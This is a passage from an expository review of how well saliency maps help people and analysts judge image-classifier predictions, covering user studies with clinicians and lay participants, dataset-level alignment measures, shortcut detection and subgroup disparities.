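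The first three rows may overstate how well REX works in practice. Stradiotti and colleagues simulated the human judgements by checking each explanation against a fixed list of features that should or should not matter. REX had more information than its competitors. It receives the explanation as input, so it can learn this rule from examples, and it also receives the faithfulness and stability measures that helped determine the labels.

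The football task is a harder test. A model estimated the chance that a shot would lead to a goal from the positions of the ball, the goalkeeper and the nearest defender. Participants who watched and played football rated 1,050 explanations, with five ratings for each. Removing careless participants and explanations on which people strongly disagreed left 718 explanations. Even without the most contentious cases, REX scored 0.64, which is clearly better than the alternatives but far from reliable.

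Stradiotti and colleagues say that REX does not try to improve predictive performance, and suggest combining it with a method that rejects likely errors. Rejecting poor explanations and rejecting likely errors can be conflicting aims. In Gao and colleagues' study, people judged 411 of the 750 saliency maps from the network with ordinary training to be unreasonable. Rejecting those 411 predictions would have removed 101 of the 134 errors, but also 310 of the 616 correct predictions. The error rate would have fallen from 18% to 10% among the remaining predictions, but more than half of the photographs would have been left to a person.

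Whether that is worthwhile depends on why the maps were unreasonable. If the network reached those 310 right answers through a shortcut, it might fail on similar photographs elsewhere, and a cautious user could reasonably withhold the answers. If the maps were unfaithful, the user would be discarding sound predictions because of a fault in the saliency method.

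## How people judge a single prediction from its saliency map

A person looking at a saliency map may notice things that a formula such as enrichment leaves out, for example that the map marks a ruler next to a mole. Researchers have tested whether maps help people judge single predictions by showing them predictions with and without maps. In most of these experiments, the maps did little to help people spot errors, and in several they made people more willing to believe the system.

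### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen asked 320 lay users whether a network's label for a photograph was right. About half judged ImageNet photographs and the rest judged photographs of dog breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the few pixels that best preserve the label's score. Others saw either three similar training photographs with the same label or a map from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without any information about the classifier. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

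| Shown in addition to label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, no saliency map changed users' accuracy by more than 1.5 points. On the dog images, users shown Extremal Perturbation maps did significantly worse than users shown only the network's confidence. Two-thirds of the labels in the experiment were wrong, half of them because Nguyen and colleagues had slightly altered the photographs to fool the network. A user who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, which is higher than any group scored on the dog images, though users did not know what proportion of the labels were wrong.

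Wrong labels are much rarer in practice, so Nguyen and colleagues also left out the altered photographs and weighted the others by how common each kind is. The maps then looked more useful on ImageNet. Accuracy was 80.8% for a rule that accepted every label above a confidence threshold, 84.8% for people who saw the confidence, and up to 88.8% for people who also saw a map. But the map of the most prominent object produced a similar gain, so at least some of the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object rather than from information about the network. On the dogs, people with maps did worse than the threshold rule.

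Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the maps often marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong. When the network mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, a heat map on the bird did not help people see the mistake, but photographs of real lorikeets made the difference in plumage obvious. Photographs also worked better than maps in a small follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time.

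These users could often recognise the object themselves. *HIVE* (2021), by Kim, Meister and colleagues, removed that advantage by hiding the names of the categories, so participants had to rely on the explanation. They ran 19 experiments with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was right. Two of the methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produced heat maps. BagNet is a network that collects evidence from small regions of the picture and predicts the category whose heat map has the highest sum. The last column applies the earlier formula for yes-or-no scores, 0.5 + (p − q)/2, to the participants' verdicts.

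| Map and pictures | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, bird species | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.53 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.58 |
| BagNet, bird species | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.59 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.51 |

Participants believed most of the wrong predictions in every row, which Kim and colleagues call confirmation bias. Unfaithful maps cannot fully explain this, because BagNet's heat map contains exactly the evidence the network adds up to reach its decision.

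A second task made it harder to go along with the network. Participants saw maps for four candidate categories and had to pick the correct one, so they had a 25% chance of guessing right. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they picked correctly 71.2% of the time when the network's prediction was right, but only 26.4% of the time, close to chance, when it was wrong. When Kim and colleagues asked instead which category the network had chosen, participants identified it in 53.6% of the wrong cases, so the maps gave some information about the network's prediction even when they barely helped people find the correct category.

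### What people look for in a map

People don't seem to judge a prediction by whether its saliency map falls on the object, since their answers correlate at most weakly with the agreement score. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between participants' confidence in a prediction and either the IoU or the pointing game result of its Grad-CAM map. Nguyen and colleagues compared the same two measures with users' accuracy on 150 correctly labelled photographs from each dataset. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.22 for IoU and 0.21 for the pointing game. For the other combinations of map and dataset, they lay between −0.12 and 0.07. A well-placed map therefore did little to help people accept a right label. This comparison can't show whether a badly placed map would help them reject a wrong label, because it included only right ones.

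People prefer maps that resemble their own view when rating the map itself. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (2021), Mohseni, Block and Ragan had 200 people rate Grad-CAM maps for photographs of cats and dogs on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared the ratings with how well each map agreed with the animal's outline and with a graded mask that combined the areas ten other people had marked as most representative. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with agreement on the graded mask and at 0.27 with agreement on the outline. Annotators tended to mark faces, and raters seem to have expected a good map to include them.

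The raters were harsher on maps that missed part of the animal (low ground truth coverage) than on maps that spilled into the background (low saliency coverage). Users may therefore fail to notice shortcuts, because a network that relies on snow or grass produces maps that highlight the background, which these raters tended to forgive. They also rated LIME's blocky patches lower than Grad-CAM's smooth blobs for the same pictures and network. Mohseni and colleagues studied the quality of maps, not of predictions, so their raters might have been more careful if they had been looking for wrong labels.

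In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024), by Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, the source of the PASTA model mentioned above, 24 annotators rated how well each explanation matched their own reasons and, separately, how much they trusted it. They rated saliency maps higher on both than explanations that list concepts. Neither rating measures whether the annotators could recognise an error.

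### Doctors' trust and doctors' accuracy

The clearest comparison of trust with accuracy comes from dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues had 116 clinicians tell melanomas from harmless moles in three phases: without help, with an AI system's diagnosis, and with the diagnosis plus an explanation. The explanation listed features such as "grey patterns" and outlined where the system had found them.

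The system's diagnoses improved the clinicians' accuracy, but adding explanations did not significantly improve it further. Two other studies made a similar comparison. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research with clinicians, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, with gradient-based saliency maps as the explanations. The other is a 2025 successor to the melanoma study. The table shows accuracy in percent (for the melanoma studies, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on moles).

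| Participants | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 clinicians, skin lesions (2024) | 66.2 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain scans | 82.5 | 87.7 | 88.5 |
| 76 dermatologists, skin lesions (2025) | – | 79.9 | 82.7 |

In the 2024 melanoma study, explanations raised clinicians' trust in the system's decisions by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. Clinicians also agreed with the system slightly more often, 79.5% of the time instead of 77.1%. When the system was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. This increase was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a 1.2-point decrease to a 10.9-point increase, so the explanations may have had no effect on how often clinicians accepted errors, or may have led them to accept considerably more.

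Chanda and colleagues also tested whether clinicians trusted the system more when its reasons matched those they had given in the first phase. They correlated trust with the overlap between the features named by the clinician and by the system, using only cases where both reached the same diagnosis. The correlation was 0.09 overall, 0.23 for melanomas and −0.10 for moles, for which the system often named a feature that many clinicians did not accept.

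Clinicians' trust depended far more on whether they agreed with the system's diagnosis than on whether they shared its reasons. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average trust was 7.6 when they agreed with the diagnosis and 4.8 when they did not. Average trust was almost the same when the system said it was confident (6.95) as when it said it was uncertain (6.96), although in other settings confidence has been one of the better guides to errors.

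### Following dermatologists' eyes

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of the three studies in which explanations significantly improved accuracy. Each of the 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, first seeing only the system's diagnosis and then also an explanation, while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points with explanations, or about half an image per person. It rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

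Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why the result differs from that of 2024. The participants only had to make a diagnosis, not rate their trust and confidence as well. The system was more accurate (86.5% against 81%), and it showed only the explanation it was most sure of instead of all of them. Some of the gain could also have come from a second look, because the explanations always came in the second phase, on images the dermatologists had already diagnosed once. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely to matter much because doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but a group that saw the images twice without explanations would have settled the question.

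Eye tracking showed that dermatologists examined a case more closely when they disagreed with the system. Without explanations, their eyes rested on an average of 19.6 points when they disagreed and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7, so disagreement added a similar number of points in both phases (5.4 without explanations and 6.0 with them). When the system was wrong, Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference between the phases. People apparently look again because the diagnosis surprises them, and the explanation gives them more to look at without drawing their attention to errors.

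### Good explanations of bad advice

None of these experiments separated the quality of the explanation from the quality of the prediction. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues did so with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggested finding alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a written explanation, or with both. The suggestion was right in 70% of cases. Three experienced radiologists had rated how much clinically correct information each explanation contained, which for a map is close to a human agreement score. Kayser and colleagues divided the cases into four groups:

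| | Highly rated explanation | Poorly rated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion right | convincing | confusing |
| Suggestion wrong | misleading | revealing |

Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly in accuracy, but explanations helped in some cases and hurt in others. In the confusing and misleading cases, the saliency map lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. In the convincing and revealing cases, the map and text together raised it by 6.3 points, 4.5 points more than the map alone, which was therefore only about 1.8 points better than no explanation. If these estimates were exact, maps would have to be convincing or revealing in about 73% of cases for people to be as accurate with the map alone as with no explanation.

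In one of the misleading cases, the AI wrongly suggested that an X-ray showed bleeding in the lungs. The explanations looked sound to the radiologists, and participants who saw them were more likely to accept the suggestion. In a revealing case, the AI wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and a poor explanation helped participants reject it.

The same problem affects human readers and automatic scores. People are more inclined to accept a prediction when its map matches expert opinion, which helps only to the extent that such maps accompany correct predictions. Kayser and colleagues report that radiologists rated the explanations much lower when the suggestions were wrong. However, the same radiologists judged both the suggestions and the explanations, so knowing that a suggestion was wrong may have lowered their opinion of the map.

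The participants' preferences poorly reflected what helped them. They ranked written explanations first and saliency maps last, below no explanation. They also thought the system with maps was less accurate, although all four versions were equally accurate. Yet when the AI was wrong, they were right 6.2 percentage points less often with a written explanation than with a map.

### Whether a more faithful map would help

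People may do poorly with saliency maps because the maps themselves are poor. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues ruled this out by simulating both the AI and its explanations. They showed 200 participants irregular curves, each with a peak or a valley hidden at a random position. The simulated AI labelled a curve A if it had a peak and B if it had a valley. A heat map marked the decisive section. Random fluctuations elsewhere in the curve were about as large as the peak or valley, so nobody could reliably find that section without the map.

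Four groups of participants saw maps that covered either 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the decisive section, depending on the group. After 20 practice curves with feedback, each participant predicted the AI's label for 20 more. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap of map and decisive section | Correct predictions of the AI's label |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

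Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% than at 100%, but did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues interpret these results as a threshold below which hardly anyone can work out what the AI is doing. In the two lowest groups, no participant got more than 75% right.

In the 100% group, whose maps were perfect, some participants predicted the labels very well while others stayed close to guessing. Only 14 of the 51 could say afterwards that the AI used peaks and valleys, and some who predicted accurately described the wrong rule. People's ratings of how well they understood the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the maps were perfect, so users of an imperfect map could not tell how little they had learned from it.

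The simulated AI never made an error, so the experiment tests whether people understand an AI, not whether they can catch its mistakes. Participants also had no prior knowledge to draw on, unlike a doctor. But the experiment suggests that modest improvements in faithfulness, the kind that deletion and insertion tests measure, may make no difference to someone reading a saliency map.

### Why the results differ

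The most favourable results come from Nguyen and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet photographs and from the 2025 melanoma study, and the least favourable from bird species and dog breeds. Prior knowledge probably explains part of this. Someone who can recognise a teapot needs only a hint about where to look, but a heat map on a dog's body doesn't help a person who cannot tell the two breeds apart. The evidence on experts is mixed. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience using a dermatoscope to examine skin lesions gained slightly more from explanations (a correlation of 0.20). The 2025 study found no such relation, but it measured experience by years as a dermatologist, not by how regularly participants used a dermatoscope.

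The explanations also differed. A Grad-CAM map only marks a place, while the melanoma systems also named the feature they found there, which a dermatologist can check. Kayser and colleagues' result for maps combined with text also suggests that adding text helps. The melanoma studies always presented text and outlines together, so they cannot show how much the outlines contributed.

The way researchers ask the question also affects the answer. *HIVE* asked participants to grade their confidence, and *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that such ratings are unreliable because people interpret vague concepts differently. The objection concerns another type of explanation that *HIVE* tested, but it could apply to heat maps too. It applies less to the task in which participants only had to choose one of four candidates. When the network was wrong about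 a bird, participants in that task did no better than chance (25%) with Grad-CAM maps and only a little better (32%) with BagNet maps.

Finally, a map that makes people more trusting improves their accuracy if most predictions are right and lowers it if most are wrong. On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues' maps made almost no difference to accuracy when two-thirds of the labels were wrong, and raised it by up to 4 points when the proportion of wrong labels was realistic. An overall gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people can tell right predictions from wrong ones, unless the researchers report accuracy separately for each.

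### Reassurance about one patient

In 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues argued that doctors should not rely on explanations for reassurance about an individual patient. According to Chanda and colleagues' summary, they held that testing a system thoroughly, both at the hospital where it was developed and elsewhere, can address doubts about its reliability without the problems that explanations introduce.

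The main problem is that a saliency map shows where the evidence was but not what it was. Suppose the map marks the lower left of a mole. The dermatologist looks there, finds an irregular border and assumes that the system used it. But the system may have used a surgical mark in the same place. The dermatologist is reassured by a reason they supplied themselves. Chanda and colleagues call the missing step the interpretability gap and trace this objection to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin.

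The experiments largely support this argument. Participants in *HIVE* found 55% to 67% of wrong predictions convincing when they saw a Grad-CAM map, and clinicians' trust depended mostly on whether they already agreed with the prediction. But even if testing establishes that nine in ten of a system's diagnoses are right, the doctor still has to decide whether the diagnosis for a particular patient is right.

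Chanda and colleagues reply that an explanation can close the gap if it names a feature that the doctor can verify. Their 2024 system diagnosed melanoma only if it detected at least two of the listed features, so those features determined the diagnosis. The 2025 system predicted the diagnosis and the features through separate outputs, which made it more accurate but weakened the link between them. A dermatologist could confirm that a feature was present and still not know whether the diagnosis depended on it, so the explanations that improved accuracy were less certain to give the system's actual reasons.

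Another reply is that explanations help people audit a system or contest a decision, even if they cannot reassure them. Auditors look for repeated faults, like the dermatologist who rejected a melanoma classifier after seeing how often it relied on artefacts. Contesting a decision involves only one case. A patient or doctor who sees that the map marks a ruler has a specific reason to ask for a second opinion, which the diagnosis alone would not give them.

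Kayser and colleagues' revealing cases show that a saliency map can help people judge a prediction, but their confusing cases show that it can also mislead them. For one X-ray, the AI correctly suggested that the patient had inhaled food or fluid into the lungs, but a poor explanation led some participants to reject the suggestion. An odd map is therefore a reason to examine the patient again, not to reverse the diagnosis. A sensible map does not justify skipping an examination the doctor would otherwise have done.

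## What many predictions show that one cannot

A single odd saliency map does not show whether the network is at fault. With many maps from the same network, an analyst can work out how often odd maps occur and whether another network produces fewer.

### Why a few examples mislead

Researchers often defend a network or a saliency method by showing a few maps that look sensible. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes this as a common way to evaluate explanations and warns that the examples may be cherry-picked. Readers cannot tell whether the maps are typical or the best of several hundred.

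The choice of label can mislead in the same way. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) criticises papers that show maps only for the correct label, because the map for a wrong label can look essentially the same.

A small sample of maps can mislead even if it is not cherry-picked. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines an image classifier of an older type than neural networks. The classifier recognised horses mainly by a source tag in the corner of the picture. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Only about a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, and maps for the rest could not reveal the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer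 and Bender, 2026) concludes that individual maps cannot show that a model consistently avoids shortcuts, because not every image contains a shortcut.

An analyst who picks five of those horse pictures at random has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of seeing no tag. The analyst needs 14 pictures to bring that chance below 5%, or 299 if the shortcut occurs in only 1% of pictures. These figures optimistically assume that the map marks the shortcut whenever it is present. Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that saliency maps are noisy and may not reveal a shortcut in every image, even if the model consistently uses it.

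A few examples also can't show how often sound networks produce maps that miss the object. Such a map is alarming only if sound networks rarely produce one.

### Averaging agreement over a dataset

Bang and colleagues address these problems with a measure they call explanation alignment. They compute an agreement score Aᵢ for each of the N images in a dataset and take the average:

EA = (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ

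Each prediction's score can be the IoU or the pointing game result. Pointing game results are either 1 or 0, so their average is the hit rate. Random noise in single maps affects the average less as the number of images grows. If the true hit rate is 26%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 4 percentage points with 100 images and 0.4 with 10,000.

Bang and colleagues first tested the measure on a shortcut they had added to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They put a small coloured square in the top left corner of each image. They trained one network on images where the square's colour was random and another on images where the square had a different colour for each digit. They computed the saliency maps from plain gradients.

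| Colours in training | Accuracy with matching colours | Accuracy with random colours | Hits on the digit | Hits on the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% | 0.0% |
| Matching the digit | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% | 93.7% |

A developer whose test images had the same matching colours would have preferred the faulty network, which was slightly more accurate on them. The developer could have found the problem by computing the hit rate on the digit, even without suspecting the square.

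The same figures show how unreliable a single map is. The highest point of the sound network's map missed the digit in 30.1% of images. It practically never hit the square, so when it missed the digit, it was usually on the plain black background. Some of these misses may make sense, because brightening a black pixel next to a stroke can turn one digit into another. But someone who saw only one of these maps might suspect a fault that the network does not have.

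The hit rate also does not measure how often the network's decisions depended on the digit. With random colours, a network that used only the square would be right about 10% of the time, but the faulty network was right 46.1% of the time. The faulty network must have used the digit's shape far more often than its 4.8% hit rate suggests.

The second experiment used a bias closer to those in real data. Bang and colleagues trained two networks to recognise smiles in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. In one network's training photographs, black hair usually went with smiling and blond hair with not smiling, at a ratio of 100 to 1. For the other network, smiling was equally common with both hair colours. On a test set with a milder bias (10 to 1), the biased network was right 93.6% of the time and the unbiased one 91.8%. On the two rare combinations of hair colour and expression, the biased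 network was right only 15% and 47% of the time.

The highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the mouth in 26.3% of the test images for the unbiased network and in 0% for the biased one. The unbiased network's maps often marked the cheeks and eyes instead, which also change when a person smiles.

Bang and colleagues then trained three networks on the balanced photographs and compared their maps with several parts of the face. The table shows the hit rates.

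| Network | Accuracy | Mouth | Nose | Eyes | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 99.4% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 2.4% | 100.0% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 1.3% | 99.9% |

The skin region covers most of the face, so a hit on the mouth or nose can also count as a hit on the skin. Accuracy alone would not distinguish these networks, but Bang and colleagues suggest avoiding one that relies on the mouth when people will be wearing masks. The table also shows that network B's maps hit the mouth almost as rarely as those of the biased network in the previous experiment, even though network B was trained on balanced data. A low hit rate on the mouth is not enough to establish a bias, because the region has to include all the evidence that a sound network might use.

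### How much one case is worth

An analyst can use the hit rates to calculate how much a single map reveals about a network. Suppose the analyst has either the biased or the unbiased smile network, without knowing which, and the first map misses the mouth. The biased network produces a miss every time and the unbiased one 73.7% of the time. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.737, so the miss favours the biased network by about 1.4 to 1.

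| Result for one image | Chance with sound network | Chance with shortcut network | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss on the mouth | 73.7% | 100% | shortcut, 1.4 to 1 |
| Hit on the mouth | 26.3% | below 0.05% | sound, over 500 to 1 |
| Hit on the digit | 69.9% | 4.8% | sound, 15 to 1 |
| Miss on the digit | 30.1% | 95.2% | shortcut, 3.2 to 1 |

If the analyst initially considers both smile networks equally likely, one miss raises the probability of the biased one from 50% to 58%. The ratios for independent images multiply, so ten misses in a row favour the biased network by (1/0.737)¹⁰, or about 21 to 1, and raise its probability to 95%. If the analyst had started at 10%, ten misses would raise it to 70%.

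A single prediction is informative when its result is common with one network and rare with the other. The saliency maps of both smile networks usually miss the mouth, so a miss barely helps to tell the networks apart. A hit is strong evidence against the biased network, whose hit rate was zero to three decimal places. In MNIST, a single hit on the digit favours the sound network by 15 to 1, since the faulty network rarely produces one.

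The calculation assumes that the images are independent. Ten photographs of the same person in the same light might all give a miss for the same reason, and would then provide little more evidence than one. The calculation also assumes that nobody selected the images by their results. The unbiased network produces ten misses in about 14 photographs on average, so someone who discarded the hits could present ten misses from either network, and those misses would not help tell which network produced them.

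The analyst must also know the hit rates. Bang and colleagues could measure them because they had trained both networks, but an analyst with an unfamiliar network has no such figures. If the sound alternative were network B, which misses the mouth 99.8% of the time, ten misses would favour the biased network by only 1.02 to 1.

Finally, the ratios are about which network produced the map, not whether a particular decision was sound. The faulty digit network used the shape in some images, so an analyst who was certain they had that network would still not know what it used in the next image.

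### Comparing networks by their averages

To see what else affects the average IoU, Bang and colleagues computed it for 195 ImageNet classifiers with between 1 million and 200 million parameters. It depended heavily on the saliency method, ranging from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, which they could apply to 150 of the networks.

Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks when both used plain gradients. Because transformers process a picture in patches, their gradient maps often consist of rectangular blocks, so Bang and colleagues advise against comparing scores between the two designs. But hit rates also differed widely between similar networks, from 68% to 89% among three convolutional networks with accuracies of 81% to 82%.

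The choice between IoU and hits mattered less, since the two rankings of the networks had a correlation of 0.90. Other choices can matter more. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) compared four saliency methods with reference regions given as outlines, boundaries, boxes and points, and determined which kind of region each method agreed with best. Switching from continuous to thresholded maps changed the answer for one of the four methods on brain scans and for three on chest CT scans. Averaging over more images does not remove this dependence on the settings.

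Networks with higher alignment were also not reliably more accurate. One small network with 63% accuracy had a hit rate of 78%, while a network with 85% accuracy had a hit rate of 45%. Bang and colleagues suggest that a network can rely on the object in the wrong way, for example if it recognises apples only by their red colour.

The researchers had expected networks with high alignment to adapt better to new tasks. They used each network's internal features to classify the small pictures in another collection, CIFAR-100, after training on one example per category. They found no correlation between alignment and accuracy. Alignment may not predict how well a network generalises, or CIFAR-100 may be too easy a test, because its pictures usually contain a single object and little background that could mislead a network.

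Accurate networks may also use valid evidence that people do not. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) compared networks with human importance maps collected through ClickMe, an online game. Beyond a certain level of accuracy, agreement with the human maps fell sharply as networks became more accurate. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that the trade-off remained when the maps were compared at a much coarser scale, so fine-grained noise does not explain it. Zhu and colleagues had found the opposite on X-rays and mammograms, but they compared only two networks on each. The more accurate networks began to use background textures, among other evidence. Such textures may be a shortcut in one setting and a useful clue in another.

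Networks can also give the same answer while their maps differ. Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, trained three networks to detect cancer on lung CT scans. The networks' predictions correlated at about 0.99, but their LIME maps correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25. Poudel and Veksler conclude that the networks reached the same diagnoses by different reasoning. The contrast is probably less dramatic than it looks, since any two accurate networks will make similar predictions on a yes-or-no task, and LIME maps vary somewhat because the method hides patches at random. Still, agreement among several networks is weak evidence that any of them used the right part of the scan.

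Poudel and Veksler also report that the maps for wrong predictions mainly marked areas outside the lungs. But the three networks together made only about a dozen errors, so this result is closer to a small set of examples than to an average over many.

### Grouping similar maps

Explanation alignment needs a reference region for every image. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which doesn't need reference regions. It computes a map for each image in a category, measures how similar each pair of maps is, and groups the maps accordingly. A person then examines the groups instead of thousands of separate maps.

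SpRAy found four groups of maps for the horse classifier. One group marked a horse and rider, another marked hurdles and other surroundings, and the other two marked the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. SpRAy also showed that a neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the pictures square, which was usually a uniform blue around aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected the maps for all 20 categories by eye. They confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

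*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy by scoring how clearly the groups separate, which helps analysts decide where to look first. A person must still judge whether a group reflects a shortcut. The groups also depend on where a feature appears in the image. Hinns and Martens point out that a watermark that appears in different corners would probably produce several groups instead of one. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggles when the shortcut is a complex feature or when very few images lack it.

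Hinns and Martens group saliency by what it falls on rather than by its position in the picture. A segmentation program finds named parts of each picture, such as eyes or hooves. Their method averages the saliency within each part, then combines the averages for parts with the same name across the dataset. They trained networks to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. The watermark stood out in the combined results once about 15% of the zebra pictures used in training had one. Accuracy on test pictures with and without watermarks barely differed until that share exceeded 25%.

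In this case, many maps clearly revealed a problem before accuracy did. But all the test pictures used for the maps had watermarks, and Hinns and Martens had told the segmentation program to look for them. An auditor who did not suspect a watermark might not have told the program to look for one.

Some shortcuts are invisible to people, so nobody could list them. For example, networks can tell a person's sex from a brain scan, although doctors generally cannot. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) divides each image into regions, ranks the regions by saliency and takes each region's median rank over the test set. It compares the resulting rankings for three networks: the one under investigation, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict sex. The network under investigation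 may be using sex as a shortcut if its ranking is more similar to the sex predictor's than the balanced network's ranking is.

The correlations grew as Achara and colleagues strengthened the link between sex and the label in the training data, and remained stable when they retrained the networks. A single map could not show this, because the evidence is a slight shift in the ranking across a whole dataset. The result is still a correlation, and to use the method, researchers need two extra networks and must already suspect a particular attribute.

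### What an average hides

A good average can hide a rare failure. Suppose a network's maps hit the annotated region in 80% of 950 ordinary X-rays but in none of 50 X-rays with a hospital tag. The overall hit rate is 76%, only four points lower than without the tagged images. Hinns and Martens acknowledge a similar problem with one way of combining their results. This method ranks a part last in every picture where the program does not find it, so a part that matters greatly in a few pictures can look unimportant.

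Calculating separate averages for different groups helps if the analyst knows which groups to compare. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, did this for networks that detect hate speech. They measured how well each saliency map matched the words that people had marked, averaged the scores for posts about each of eight demographic groups, and took the largest difference between any two groups:

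gap = max |μ_g − μ_h|

Here μ_g and μ_h are the averages for groups g and h. Talukdar and colleagues point out that averages for small groups are less certain. A group with a quarter as many posts has about twice the standard error. Noise will also make the largest gap among eight averages greater than zero even if the true averages are equal, so a small gap may not reflect a real difference between groups.

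A real gap in agreement between groups may arise because the saliency maps are less faithful for one group, rather than because the model had worse reasons for its predictions. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) found that the faithfulness of explanations for language models often differed by gender.

*Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026), a study of screening for diabetic eye disease, found that average saliency patterns differed much less between demographic groups than the network's performance did. The similarity of the patterns was not significantly related to performance.

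The groups that matter may also be missing from the records. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched medical images for subgroups automatically and found larger differences in performance between them than between the usual groups. The network detected from 10% to 98% of real cases, depending on the subgroup. An overall average or a comparison of men and women might not reveal such a difference.

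Averaging also preserves any error that affects most maps in the same way. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes a network trained on images in which a marker accompanied one category. On test images without the marker, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map still fell on the marker's usual location 92% of the time, compared with 56% for plain gradients. The textbook interprets this as a sign that the network still depends on that location. That may be right, since the absence of a marker can also be evidence. But if the maps were wrong about these images, adding more maps would make the figure more precise without correcting the error.

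### A person's own case

A patient who asks about their own X-ray needs an explanation of that one decision, which an average can't provide. Even if a network's saliency maps hit the annotated region in 95% of cases, the patient's X-ray might be among the other 5%.

That explanation can be hand-picked too. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine that Alice asks a lender, Bob, why he rejected her application. He replies that she would have received the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but he withholds another true explanation, that she would have received the loan if she had been a man. Bob had said he prefers explanations with the fewest changes, so by his own rule he should have given her the second one.

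Hinns and colleagues studied counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to the input that would reverse a model's decision. They found that legitimate explanations vary so much that even an auditor with full access to the procedure may be unable to detect when a provider has shown only the most reassuring one. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures instead of relying on detection afterwards. A provider can choose among saliency maps in the same way, by trying several methods, labels and cut-offs. A hospital could prevent this by fixing all three before seeing any patient's result, but that would not make the map faithful.
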